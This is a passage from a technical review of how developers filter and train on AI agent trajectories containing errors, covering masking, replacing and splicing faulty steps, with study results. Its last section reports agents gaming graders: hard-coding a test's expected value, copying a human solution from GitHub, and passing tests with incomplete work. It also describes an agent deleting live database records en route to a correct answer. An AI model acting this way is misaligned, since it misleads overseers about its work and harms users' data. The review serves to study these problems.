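A next-step rule has $w = 1$, and an any-later-step rule has $w = T$. The developer also has to decide whether every marked error needs a correction or one is enough. A run with no marked errors automatically passes if the rule requires every error to be corrected and fails if it requires at least one correction, so clean runs need their own rule.

The simplest detectors look for exception text or check a tool's status code. Others search the output with regular expressions. *TraceGraph* (2026) describes a fixed set of patterns for Python tracebacks, failed tests, syntax errors, failed imports, missing files and timeouts. It uses them to remind a coding agent of its last error, but a filter could use the same patterns.

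Clicking the wrong button on a screen often produces no error message. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, therefore uses models as judges. Two of them find and remove wrong steps from both successful and failed runs. Another labels the remaining steps by whether the agent reflects effectively on an earlier mistake.

### The next step or any later step?

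In the orders example, the agent lists the columns after the `KeyError` and corrects its query one step later. Suppose an error counts as corrected when a step queries the returns column successfully. A next-step rule, which checks only the step right after the error, would drop this run because that step only lists the columns. It would keep a run in which the agent made a lucky guess of "returned" straight away, even though listing the columns is a sounder way to diagnose the error.

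The developer could use a weaker test that accepts any step that runs without an exception. Listing the columns would then count as a correction, but so would printing today's date. The table compares the two tests with both windows. Every run in it begins with the same `KeyError` and ends in "12.5%", and the filter requires a correction for every marked error.

| What the agent does after the `KeyError` | Next step runs | Next step queries the column | Any later step runs | Any later step queries the column |
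|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the columns, then queries "returned" | keep | drop | keep | keep |
| Queries "returned" straight away | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Queries "Returns", gets a second `KeyError`, lists the columns, then queries "returned" | drop | drop | keep | keep |
| Reads the share from a summary file | keep | drop | keep | drop |
| Prints the date, then guesses | keep | drop | keep | drop |

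The last column gives the most sensible results, although it's debatable whether the filter should discard the run with the summary file. It also requires the most work, because the developer has to define a successful repair for each kind of error.

A next-step rule also rejects long runs more often, because they tend to contain more errors. If an agent fixes 70% of its errors in the very next step, and the errors are independent, a run with one error has a 70% chance of passing and a run with five has a 17% chance. Long tasks would then become rare in the training set even if the agent eventually fixed every error.

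### Rules that developers have published

Wang and colleagues used an early rule to build CodeActInstruct, a dataset that deliberately kept runs with corrected errors. They selected from successful runs of more than two turns, and the correction could come anywhere "in later interactions". In practice, runs had few turns in which to make a correction. The prompt for questions about tables, for example, allowed only five turns in total.

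Wang and colleagues also removed successful runs in which every code execution had failed. The agent must have found the answer some other way, perhaps by guessing, and the researchers didn't want a student model to learn to run broken code and still answer correctly. Two more rules removed runs in the wrong format and runs in which the agent didn't respond to the user.

Together, these rules removed only 3.5% of the runs. They kept 6,728 of 6,985 runs by GPT-3.5 and Claude models and 411 of 413 by GPT-4. If the rules had required a corrected error, nearly every successful run of more than two turns would have had to contain one. More probably, the rules also kept most error-free runs. CodeActInstruct is therefore a poor guide to what a strict error-correction filter would do.

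In *VeriGraph*, Jin and colleagues limit errors instead of selecting for them. They discard runs in which more than half of the code cells fail, but keep a small share of runs with "recoverable errors", local mistakes that leave the structure of the run and its final answer intact and that the agent later corrects or safely bypasses. The orders run qualifies because only one of its three cells failed. If the agent had tried "return" and "Returns" before "returned", two of three cells would have failed and the filter would have discarded the run. In a run of ten cells, the same two errors would be within the limit.

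For their single-step training examples, Jin and colleagues discard an example if the step to be learned produces an error, but allow errors in the earlier steps that serve as context. The orders run would give them examples for the second and third steps, both with the `KeyError` in context, and none for the first. This rule needs no window, because a step that only lists the columns qualifies if it is valid and runs.

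In *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that answers questions about share-price charts by writing code. They sorted its practice runs into those solved without an error, those solved after the agent corrected an error, and those it never solved. They deliberately kept the second group along with the first, and together these supplied the 32,184 training runs.

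During practice, GPT-5.6 acted as a teacher with access to the reference answer. It checked whether each operation the agent proposed was useful and aimed at the right dates and parts of the chart. Rejected proposals never ran and don't appear in the training data, so the recorded errors are ones the teacher did not reject. Zhang and colleagues then trimmed redundant steps from the successful runs, but kept each error, the agent's reflection on it and the correction.

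Each trimmed run also had to work when replayed from the original charts in a clean environment, with all of its code executing successfully. Taken literally, this condition would exclude the orders run, because its first query can never execute, so the replay presumably exempts the recorded error.

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), the MiroMind team's report on its web research agents, says that rule-based filtering removes trajectories with faults such as "failing to retry after errors". It does not give the exact rule or the window for a retry. What should count as a retry depends on the error. Sending the same request again makes sense after a timeout, but after a `KeyError` the same query will only fail again, so a filter that looked for a repeated call would favour the wrong response.

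The *OffSeeker* filter by Zhou and colleagues discards runs with failed tools, so it doesn't need to test whether an error was corrected. But a tool can fail because a website is down, which isn't the agent's fault, and the filter then also removes runs in which the agent handled the problem well.

### What counts as a correction?

*Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), which studies agents that act in a physical or simulated space, has the weakest test in these papers. It counts a run with a malformed tool call as recovered if any later call is valid. All 1,351 runs in which the small model Qwen3-VL-2B made such an error pass this test. The paper reasonably uses this result to show that a formatting slip rarely ruins a whole run, but a filter based on the test would have removed none of those runs.

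A program that runs after a repair can still be wrong. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), coding agents calculated figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. In one set-up, an agent whose program failed received a diagnosis and tried again, which happened in 20 of 90 runs. All 20 repaired programs ran, but only 14 gave exactly the right result. A filter that checked only whether the program ran would have accepted the other six as corrected, leaving an outcome filter to catch them.

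In another set-up, the agent wrote a new program without a diagnosis, and 10 of 15 such attempts (67%) gave exactly the right result, compared with 70% of the diagnosed repairs. The samples are small, but a successful second attempt seems to be weak evidence that the agent understood its first mistake.

When a run contains several errors, the filter also has to match each one to its correction. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) does this while constructing training runs for agents that call tools before the full request has arrived. For each premature wrong call, it searches the reference plan for a similar call using embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts). If it finds one, the agent should have modified its call. Otherwise, the agent should have removed it. The queries for "return" and "returned" would match easily. A query for the wrong year would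 also closely resemble the query for the right one, so similarity can't establish which of two matched calls is correct.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies a much stricter test as part of its method for diagnosing failed runs. A language model has to quote both the agent's wrong claim and the evidence that contradicts it. The error counts as resolved only if a later step returns to the same point and supplies quotable evidence that replaces the claim. In the orders run, the wrong claim is that the table has a column called "return", and the list of columns replaces it. The agent therefore gets credit for its diagnosis under this test, which it did not under the next-step rule.

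Qi and colleagues also distinguish clean from costly resolutions. A resolution is costly if the agent needed more than half of the run to reach it, which may leave too few steps to finish the task. The method checks unresolved errors for a lasting effect, such as a wrong order that the agent can't take back, and classifies those without one as latent.

To see how often agents repair their mistakes, three computer science students annotated 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps and found 381 errors. In each run, one error caused the failure. Of the other 331, agents later repaired 205 (62%), 104 persisted to the end, and 22 were never repaired but did no damage. In one of those 22 cases, an agent counted four search results as two, but nothing later depended on the number. All the repairs occurred in runs that failed, so a developer who selects for repaired errors still needs an outcome filter.

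### Errors without a message

A silent error is a mistake that raises no exception. It can come from a tool. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, defines this kind as correctly formatted but wrong output, such as an out-of-date price. A silent error can also come from the agent's own code. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a database query that runs without an exception but groups the data by the wrong key, and an agent that says it excluded trial accounts when its query included them.

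Such errors are common in data analysis. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports an audit of 580 runs in which a data agent had scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. In the Eurostat experiment, between 21% and 65% of the programs that ran gave a wrong result, depending on the set-up. In the worst set-up, the most common mistake was filtering the data incorrectly.

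An outcome filter would remove most of these runs because their answers are wrong. A silent error that the agent notices and fixes is harder for an error-correction filter to handle. Suppose the agent in the orders example divides the number of returned orders by the number of customers and gets 125%. It realises that a share can't exceed 100% and divides by the number of orders instead. This is arguably a better example of recovery than fixing a misspelt column name, but a filter based on exceptions detects neither the error nor the correction.

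Checks written for the task can find some silent errors. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built computer models of factories, and 30 of the models ran without raising an error but gave wrong answers. A check that the model could be built and run caught none of them, while checks on the model's behaviour caught 16. Fifteen of these had the same mistake, which was to count a worker as busy during a break. A single rule, that no resource may be busy while its station is stopped, caught all 15 without a false alarm. The checks caught only one of the other 15 errors and missed the cases in which the agent had misread the specification.

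A language model can judge steps without a rule for each mistake, but it isn't very reliable on long runs. Qi and colleagues asked seven models to name the step that caused each failure. Averaged over seven sets of runs, the models chose exactly the right step in 20% to 31% of cases, and the *TRAJDEBUG* method did in 34%. On programming runs, which averaged 120 steps, the best of the seven models was right in 17% of cases and *TRAJDEBUG* in 24%. Human annotators also agreed less often on these runs than on shorter customer-service conversations.

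These figures are a reason to check a sample of a judge's labels by hand before relying on them, though they don't directly measure how well a judge would work in a filter. The models had to pick one step out of many without a reference answer, whereas a judge in a filter must assess every error and usually has the answer.

### Failures that aren't mistakes

Detectors also mark steps in which nothing went wrong. Programmers usually reproduce a bug before fixing it, so a good run may begin with a script that crashes as intended. A next-step rule drops the run if the agent next reads the source code. If the rule uses a longer window that includes the script's eventual success, the filter records a corrected error although the agent never made one.

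In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use regular expressions to find error messages in the terminal output of programming agents, and exclude the faulty steps from the training loss. They make an exception for errors that arise when the agent reproduces a bug or runs test files, so the filter would presumably also miss a genuine typing mistake in one of the agent's own test files.

Simple patterns cause further false alarms, such as when a search for "error" matches a column called "error_rate". Status codes can cause them too. The search command `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which many programs treat as failure, even if the agent only wanted to confirm that a name was unused.

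### Errors that the code hides

Python programs can catch their own exceptions. If the agent puts its query inside a `try` block and adds an `except` block that retries with "returned", the error and the correction both happen within one step. The program finishes normally, so the filter marks nothing. That is harmless here, but an `except` block that sets the share to 0 would hide the error without correcting it.

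Data libraries offer similar shortcuts. In pandas, a Python library for tables, the option `errors="coerce"` turns any value it can't convert into a blank. If some order dates are in a European format, the agent may lose those orders without any message and then calculate the share from the rest.

The software around the agent can also hide errors. The agent that generated the runs for *SWE-Lego* often requested lines beyond the end of a file, such as lines 345 to 381 of a 380-line file. Tao and colleagues automatically adjusted these requests so that they worked. The software for *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* corrects wrong tool and parameter names before it executes a call. This saves the agent wasted steps, but if the log stores the call as the model wrote it, the run contains a faulty call followed by a normal result, and a detector that reads only the results will miss the error.

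### Errors that the agent works around

An agent can also get past an error without repairing it, as the agent in the table does when it reads the share from a summary file. Developers disagree about such runs. Jin and colleagues accept an error if the agent "safely bypassed" it, which suits analysts who care mainly about the result. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains agents to analyse disasters from geographic data, argues that raw successful runs are poor training material because a run can break the rules for individual steps and still succeed when later actions compensate.

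Its solution is to replace each faulty action with one that the developers can check against the task's requirements. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build training tasks and data for agents, calls this approach correction, as opposed to filtering, and uses the same term for rewriting, relabelling and editing. In the orders run, correction would replace the query for "return" with a step that lists the columns. This would remove the mistake from the training data, along with the example of how to recover from it.

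## Does training on corrected errors teach recovery or repeat the errors?

Training on corrected errors can teach both the recovery and the error. Ordinary fine-tuning on the orders run, for example, trains the student to cause the `KeyError` as well as to recover from it. A developer can teach only the recovery by leaving the faulty step out of the loss, which raised the scores of two coding agents by two to three points. Whether a student recovers from its own mistakes depends largely on which model made the mistakes in its training data.

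Making the error and recovering from it are trained by different terms of the loss. In the orders run, the term for step 1 raises the probability that the student queries "return" given only the question. The term for step 2 raises the probability that it lists the columns given the question, the failed query and the `KeyError`. Masking step 1 in the loss stops training the student to make the error but still trains it to recover, because the failed query stays in the context of step 2.

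The harm from leaving faulty steps unmasked depends on how often the same mistake occurs. Suppose a developer keeps 100 successful runs on the orders question, of which 60 begin by querying "return" and 40 by listing the columns. A student that fits this data closely will begin with the error 60% of the time, or every time if it always takes the most probable action. If the faulty steps are masked, the student learns its first step only from the 40 good openings, but it still learns from the other 60 runs what to do after a `KeyError`.

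### Four treatments of the same error

Besides masking, the developer can train on everything, replace the faulty step with a corrected one, or splice the start of a failed run onto the later steps of a successful one. Suppose another attempt queries the column "return", then "Returns", then gives up and answers "14%". To splice it, the developer cuts it after the first `KeyError`, adds a sentence in which the agent acknowledges the mistake, and attaches the steps of a run that listed the columns.

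| Treatment | Error in the context of later steps? | What the student learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | yes | the query for "return", the column listing, the query for "returned", the answer |
| Mask the faulty step | yes | the column listing, the query for "returned", the answer |
| Replace the faulty step | no | the column listing, the query for "returned", the answer |
| Splice | yes, from a failed run | the acknowledgement, the column listing, the query for "returned", the answer |

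The student imitates the same text under masking and replacement, but masking has it list the columns after an error, while replacement has it list them at the start. Listing them at the start prevents the error but gives no practice in handling one. A spliced run looks almost the same as a masked one, but its opening comes from a run that an outcome filter would have discarded. Splicing can therefore supply examples of recovery for tasks on which the agent rarely recovers unaided.

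### Masking the faulty step

The *SWE-Lego* experiment is the most direct comparison of masking with training on everything. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on programming runs by a much larger teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B. They kept each run whole as context and masked the steps flagged by their error patterns. They also tried a curriculum that put short runs before long ones. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student solved.

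| | 8B, train on everything | 8B, errors masked | 32B, train on everything | 32B, errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 39.4% | 41.8% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Short runs first | 40.2% | 42.2% | 50.4% | 52.6% |

Masking added between 2.0 and 3.0 points in all four comparisons. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so 2 points is ten tasks, and any one of these gains could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain all four. The scores measure solved tasks, not recoveries, so the students may have improved because they made fewer errors, handled errors better, or both.

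Searching for error messages misses badly reasoned steps that ran without an error, so other developers have a language model judge each step. For the *ToolMind Technical Report*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of simulated conversations in which an assistant calls tools for a user. After discarding poor conversations, they had a judge rate each assistant turn, then made a separate training example for each turn that passed. Each example contains the whole conversation up to and including that turn, with any rejected turns left in, but only the final turn counts towards the loss.

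If the judge rejects the query for "return", the orders run yields an example for each later turn and none for the query. But the judge's prompt contains only the conversation so far and the response to be rated, so the judge would have to reject the query without the `KeyError` that the tool returned next. The query might well pass, because "return" is a reasonable name for a column.

The results are mixed. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their simulated conversations with and without judging the turns. Judging raised the score on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, from 35.3% to 42.3%, and on BFCL-v4, a test of tool calling, from 44.1% to 46.9%. On τ²-bench, the score fell from 41.7% to 38.9%. The whole gain on τ-bench came from its airline tasks, of which there are only 50, while the retail score did not change. Yang and colleagues conclude that judging turns significantly improves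 performance, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

In *Iris*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a judge more cautiously for their web search agents. They worry that a search that looks wasteful by itself is often sensible exploration. So they first had the judge criticise a sample of runs freely, then turned its recurring criticisms into a list of criteria. The judge labels each turn "KEEP" or "MASK" based on the question, the reference answer and the neighbouring turns, and masked turns stay in the context.

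The judge may mask at most 10% of the turns in a run. Taken literally, this means it can't mask any turn in a run with fewer than ten, so the failed query in the orders run would still count toward the loss. The larger of the two agents scored 88.6% on BrowseComp, a difficult test of web research, but Liu and colleagues didn't train a version without masking, so the effect of masking on that score is unknown.

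### Replacing the error

Masking leaves the failed query and its error message in the context. Xu, Chen and Li (2026) argue in *CLEANER* that accumulated code and error messages distract models from the task, especially small models, which often produce one failed script after another. Their method removes the failed code and error messages during reinforcement learning, before the model trains on the run.

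When a script fails, the software sets the run aside and shows the model the error. The model has up to three attempts to write a script that runs. If one succeeds, the software goes back to the point of failure and inserts the working script there, as if it had been the first attempt. How much it replaces depends on the similarity of the two scripts, measured from 0 to 1 by the characters they share in the same order:

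- If the similarity is at least 0.5, the software assumes a slip in the code. It keeps the original reasoning and swaps only the script.
- If the similarity is lower, it assumes that the plan was wrong and replaces the reasoning as well.

In the orders run, the step after the `KeyError` lists the columns. The one-line scripts `df["return"].mean()` and `df.columns` have a similarity of about 0.3, so the column listing would replace the entire failed step, including its reasoning. The resulting run makes sense, but the new reasoning may still mention the removed error.

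If the agent had instead guessed "returned" straight away, the similarity would be 0.95. The cleaned run would then open with the right column name, and nothing in the context would show where the name came from. A student trained to imitate such runs learns to guess names confidently. Replacement has this weakness whenever the corrected step relies on information from the error message.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with the same reinforcement learning without rollback. Their headline scores also use rollback during the test, which helps the model independently of what it learned. The middle column below shows scores without rollback during the test. All scores are for Qwen3-4B.

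| Test | Trained without rollback | Trained with rollback | Trained and tested with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 66.7% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 59.4% | 64.6% | 67.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.9% | 59.8% | 60.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 26.6% | 26.6% | 26.8% |

The model therefore keeps most of the improvement when it has to work alone. The improvement on AIME 2025 is less certain than it looks, because with the learning rate halved, the model trained without rollback reached 63.3%, against 64.2% with rollback.

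Even Xu and colleagues left some errors in when training their other model, the older Qwen2.5-7B. They cleaned 70% of the runs and left 30% unchanged so that the model would keep its ability to debug. They don't compare this mixture with others, so the right proportion is an open question.

Xu and colleagues also tried to learn from the discarded errors by pairing each failed call with its correction and training the model to prefer the correction, with the loss computed only on the call's tokens. The model became slightly better at repairing snippets of code but no better at solving whole problems, and it collapsed later in training. They suspect that most failed calls result from faulty reasoning, which this training didn't address.

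*CLEANER* doesn't settle what a developer should do before fine-tuning, because it uses reinforcement learning. Like an outcome filter, this training treats every step of a successful run equally, but it also penalizes failed runs and keeps sampling new runs from the current model.

### Splicing a failed start onto a good ending

In *Agent-R*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead deliberately create runs that contain errors. Their agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B, explores each task as a tree, so many runs share an opening before diverging. They pair a run that scored below 0.2 out of 1 with a better one that branched from the same point. The minimum score for the better run rises from 0.5 to 1 over three rounds of training.

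The agent then reads its own failed run and names the first step it considers wrong. The software cuts the run after that step, adds one of ten prewritten remarks acknowledging a mistake, and attaches the continuation of the better run. The loss covers only the remark and the continuation, so the failed steps serve as context, as they do with masking.

A baseline isolates the effect of the cutting point by using the same kind of material but splicing at the end of the failed run. In the orders example, the agent would answer "14%" before it reconsidered. Yuan and colleagues also tested recovery itself in *Agent-R*. They took runs in which the original Llama model had scored 0, cut them at a random step, and let each trained agent continue from there. The table shows average scores over three environments: an online shop, a set of school science experiments and a crafting game.

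| Training data | Ordinary tasks | Continuing a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own perfect runs only | – | 10.8 |
| Successful runs, then pairs of good and bad runs (ETO) | 65.1 | 13.1 |
| Failed runs spliced at the end | 62.4 | 35.7 |
| Failed runs spliced at the first error | 70.7 | 46.8 |

The right-hand column is the strongest evidence in this section that an agent can learn recovery from examples. The agent trained only on perfect runs scored 31.4 in the online shop, compared with 48.2 for the agent trained on early splices, but it almost never recovered in the other two environments. In the crafting game, it rescued none of the failed runs, while the agent trained on early splices rescued 43%. ETO beat late splicing on ordinary tasks but did far worse from a bad start, which shows that an agent can score well on ordinary tasks and still be poor at recovery.

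The agents trained on spliced data also got stuck repeating the same few actions less often. With training, they placed the first error in a failed run earlier, at an average of 3 to 5 actions from the start, down from 8 to 12, depending on the environment. Cutting the run earlier isn't necessarily more accurate, but it lets the agent practise reacting sooner.

Unlike masking, splicing attaches a continuation from a run in which the failed steps never happened, so its observations may not match the state those steps left behind. The splice is harmless if the failed step queried a column that doesn't exist, because the orders table is unchanged. But if the failed steps had deleted half of the orders, the continuation would still report 12.5%, and the student would learn that a bad action has no consequences.

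### Two experiments from 2024

The dispute over training on corrected errors predates these agents. Two 2024 experiments with mathematics problems reached nearly opposite conclusions, and the differences between them explain much of what followed.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. The typical mistake in such problems is to calculate a quantity before knowing the others it depends on. Ye and colleagues inserted this mistake into the training solutions, each time followed by a "go back" marker and the correct step. On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when each solution step in the training data had a 50% chance of starting with an error. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the one with errors in its data had fewer problems to learn from.

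Masking the errors made little difference. Averaged over all the tests, models scored 91.8% when trained without errors, 97.5% with unmasked errors and 97.7% with masked ones. Training on errors didn't make the models error-prone, either. When 20% of the training steps had errors, the model trained without masking went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem.

This can fit with the gains from masking in *SWE-Lego* because Ye and colleagues chose their errors at random, so no particular error was common. They give the example of a step with two correct continuations and eight possible mistakes. If half of the training examples contain a mistake, each correct continuation has a probability of 25% and each mistake about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will still be right. An agent's errors aren't random. "return" is the obvious guess for a column of returned orders, so a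 teacher may make the same mistake in run after run, until it is the most likely opening in the data.

Ye and colleagues also tried to teach error correction to a model trained only on error-free solutions, using LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting only a small number of parameters. This brought no significant improvement. Adjusting all the parameters worked, but only with about as much data as the original training. Detecting errors took almost no extra training. A small addition to the model predicted with 99% accuracy whether the next quantity was ready to calculate. Today's base models have presumably been trained on many debugging sessions and corrected mistakes before fine-tuning, so they may need much less training to learn error correction.

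The other experiment is SCoRe, from Google DeepMind. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve a mathematics problem, then check its solution and revise it if necessary, without telling it whether its first answer was right. For the first kind of training data in the table, they kept only the attempts that turned a wrong answer into a right one, which is in effect an error-correction filter.

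| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Corrected errors only | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Corrected errors, plus answers right both times | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

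A model fine-tuned only on corrected errors changed more right answers to wrong ones than it had before fine-tuning, because the first answer was wrong in every training example. Adding examples in which the first answer was right and stayed the same fixed this, but it also made the model less likely to change any answer. The largest gain from the first answer to the second after fine-tuning was 1.8 points.

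Kumar and colleagues traced part of the failure to a mismatch between the mistakes in the data and those the trained model made. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of wrong answers from an earlier version of itself, but worse at correcting its new ones. In programming, fine-tuning raised its success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when it revised its own programs, its second attempt scored 1.8 points lower than its first, whereas before training it had scored 3.0 points higher.

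SCoRe replaces the fixed examples with reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts. The first stage rewards better second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's, because otherwise the model would improve its first answer and repeat it. The main stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the improvement between them, which becomes a penalty if the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. After training, second answers scored 4.4 points higher than first answers in mathematics and 12.2 points higher in programming.

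### Whose errors does the student practise on?

Later work has mostly accepted Kumar and colleagues' diagnosis. *Agent-R* collects new failed runs from the current agent in each round, and *CLEANER* repairs errors as the model makes them, but a developer who fine-tunes once on a teacher's runs does neither.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether training on invented errors teaches models to correct their own. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced each of up to four steps with an error, an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They masked the errors and trained on the rest.

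The invented errors were realistic. For multiplication, more than 95% of the errors that a model with ordinary fine-tuning made also appeared, character for character, in a large sample of the invented errors. The table shows how often the trained models detected an error in the previous step.

| Model and task | Invented errors noticed | Real errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
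| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Noticing an error also wasn't enough to ensure that a model corrected it. In the last row, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the invented errors but only 40% of the real ones, and it repeated the original mistake in a quarter of its failures. Overall accuracy rose by about 10 points for two of the models on Sudoku and hardly at all otherwise.

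Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters as much as its form. The model can detect an invented error because it is placed at random, often in a step that the model would have got right. But a real error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, and repeating that calculation to check it gives the same answer.

With a tool, the student doesn't have to detect every error itself. Python raises the `KeyError` whether or not the student was uncertain about "return". The pessimistic conclusions from these mathematics experiments therefore only partly apply to agents. They still apply to silent errors, such as a filter for the wrong year, which the student must detect without an error message.

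### When errors in the context do harm

The case for removing errors altogether rests on evidence that models tend to follow what they have just read. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used problems that good open models solved only some of the time. They gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. On problems from AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 65% with no earlier solution to 41% with one wrong solution and 30% with two. GPT-5's accuracy changed much less, by between +1 and −6 points on four sets of competition problems after one wrong solution.

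Cheng and colleagues found that in the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, solutions written after a wrong attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions written from scratch were. They treated each solution, an arithmetic expression, as a tree and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into the other.

Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly rejected the solution itself, its next attempt was still much worse. The Nemotron models recovered, and sometimes did better than without the earlier solution. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned models to start over after judging an earlier solution wrong. This helped, but the models still did worse than with an empty context.

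This evidence supports *CLEANER*'s claim that errors in the context degrade what comes next. But deployed agents make errors too, and those errors stay in the context unless the surrounding software deletes them. A student trained only on cleaned runs would then encounter its first `KeyError` with no training in how to recover, like the agents in *Agent-R* that had seen only perfect runs.

Keeping errors in the context is better when the tool clearly reports what went wrong, the correction follows soon after, and the mistakes resemble the student's own. The orders run meets the first two conditions. The third depends on the teacher, because a much stronger model may make few of the mistakes that its student will make. The student's own runs are the best source of those mistakes. The faulty step should normally carry no loss, since masking has little downside and the only evidence that it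 is unnecessary comes from randomly placed errors. The training set also needs plenty of clean runs, or the student may learn to treat correct work as wrong, as Gemini did.

Removing errors makes more sense when they are numerous and uninformative, as when a small model fails five times in a row on the same script, or when the agent's software will discard failed calls in deployment anyway. It also makes sense when the agent got past an error only by luck, because a model can't learn diagnosis from the steps that follow. The step that replaces the error then has to be something the agent could have known to do at that point, such as listing the columns.

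These studies rarely measure recovery separately from overall success. The test in *Agent-R* is easy to copy. It cuts the student's failed runs partway through and counts how many the student can still finish. If masking or cleaning raises the ordinary score but not the score on this test, the student has learned to avoid errors but not to repair them.

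## What can be wrong with a trajectory that ends in the right answer?

A run can reach the right answer through a lucky guess, errors that cancel out, a copied solution, a trick that satisfies the grader, or an action that does damage elsewhere. An outcome filter keeps all of these runs. Some developers therefore also filter runs by judging their steps, and in two experiments this produced better agents than filtering by outcome alone. But the judges used for this miss many false steps and reject a good deal of sound work. A student model can also pick up unwanted behaviour from data in which every answer is correct.

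### Why a right answer is weak evidence about the steps

Suppose a share $q$ of an agent's runs is soundly reasoned, and all of these reach the right answer. If an unsound run also reaches it with probability $\lambda$, the unsound share of the runs that an outcome filter keeps is

$$\frac{(1-q)\lambda}{q + (1-q)\lambda}$$

The table gives this share for two kinds of question, with invented values.

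| | Numeric answer ($\lambda = 0.02$) | Yes or no ($\lambda = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task ($q = 0.6$) | 1.3% | 25% |
| Hard task ($q = 0.1$) | 15% | 82% |

A matching final answer is good evidence that the agent's steps were sound only if the answer is hard to reach by accident and the agent usually reasons well.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), three strong models answered 79 difficult physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

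Most of these errors were harmless. In eight solutions, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder, so lucky answers are probably more common elsewhere.

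### Right answers by wrong means

One of those two solutions was a lucky guess. The question asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down", which is right because the added mass lowers the frequency, but its argument was about the amplitude, a different quantity.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose 100 of the 800 orders placed in 2023 were returned, a return rate of 12.5%. The agent mistakenly includes 200 orders from 2022 and counts 25 exchanges as returns, so it divides 125 by 1,000 and still gets 12.5%. A student trained on this run learns both mistakes, which will almost never cancel out in another table.

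Sometimes the agent looks up the answer instead of working it out. METR's *Research Update* describes a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 programming tasks from two open-source projects. In several runs, the agent found the human programmer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded those runs after reading them. An outcome filter would have kept any that passed the tests, even though looking up the solution only works for problems that somebody has already solved.

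A trajectory can end in the right answer because the task supplied too much of the solution. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to calibrate a radio telescope's measurements. The first version came with tools that did the numerical fitting, so the agent passed without writing any of it. Zou and colleagues removed those tools, and the next agent had to build and revise the fit itself.

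An agent can take a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the task. If a faulty test expects 10 as the largest of three numbers that include 30, the agent can pass by adding a line that returns 10 for exactly those inputs, even though 10 is wrong. Even without a shortcut, an agent can pass the tests and leave much of the job undone. METR reviewed by hand 15 submissions from an agent using an early-2025 model, including four that passed the project's tests, and found none ready to use. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Newer agents may well produce more complete work.

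*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that even a complete log of the prompts, responses and verdicts from reinforcement learning isn't enough to determine which accepted responses are correct, so keeping better records doesn't solve the problem of shortcuts.

Harmful side effects are the remaining case. Suppose the agent deletes apparent duplicates from the company's live database before it counts the orders. It answers "12.5%", and a grader that compares answers accepts a run that destroyed records. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, a benchmark of 320 everyday and professional tasks, guard against this with a multiplier:

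$$s_{\text{task}} = s_{\text{safe}}\,(0.8\,s_{\text{comp}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{rob}})$$

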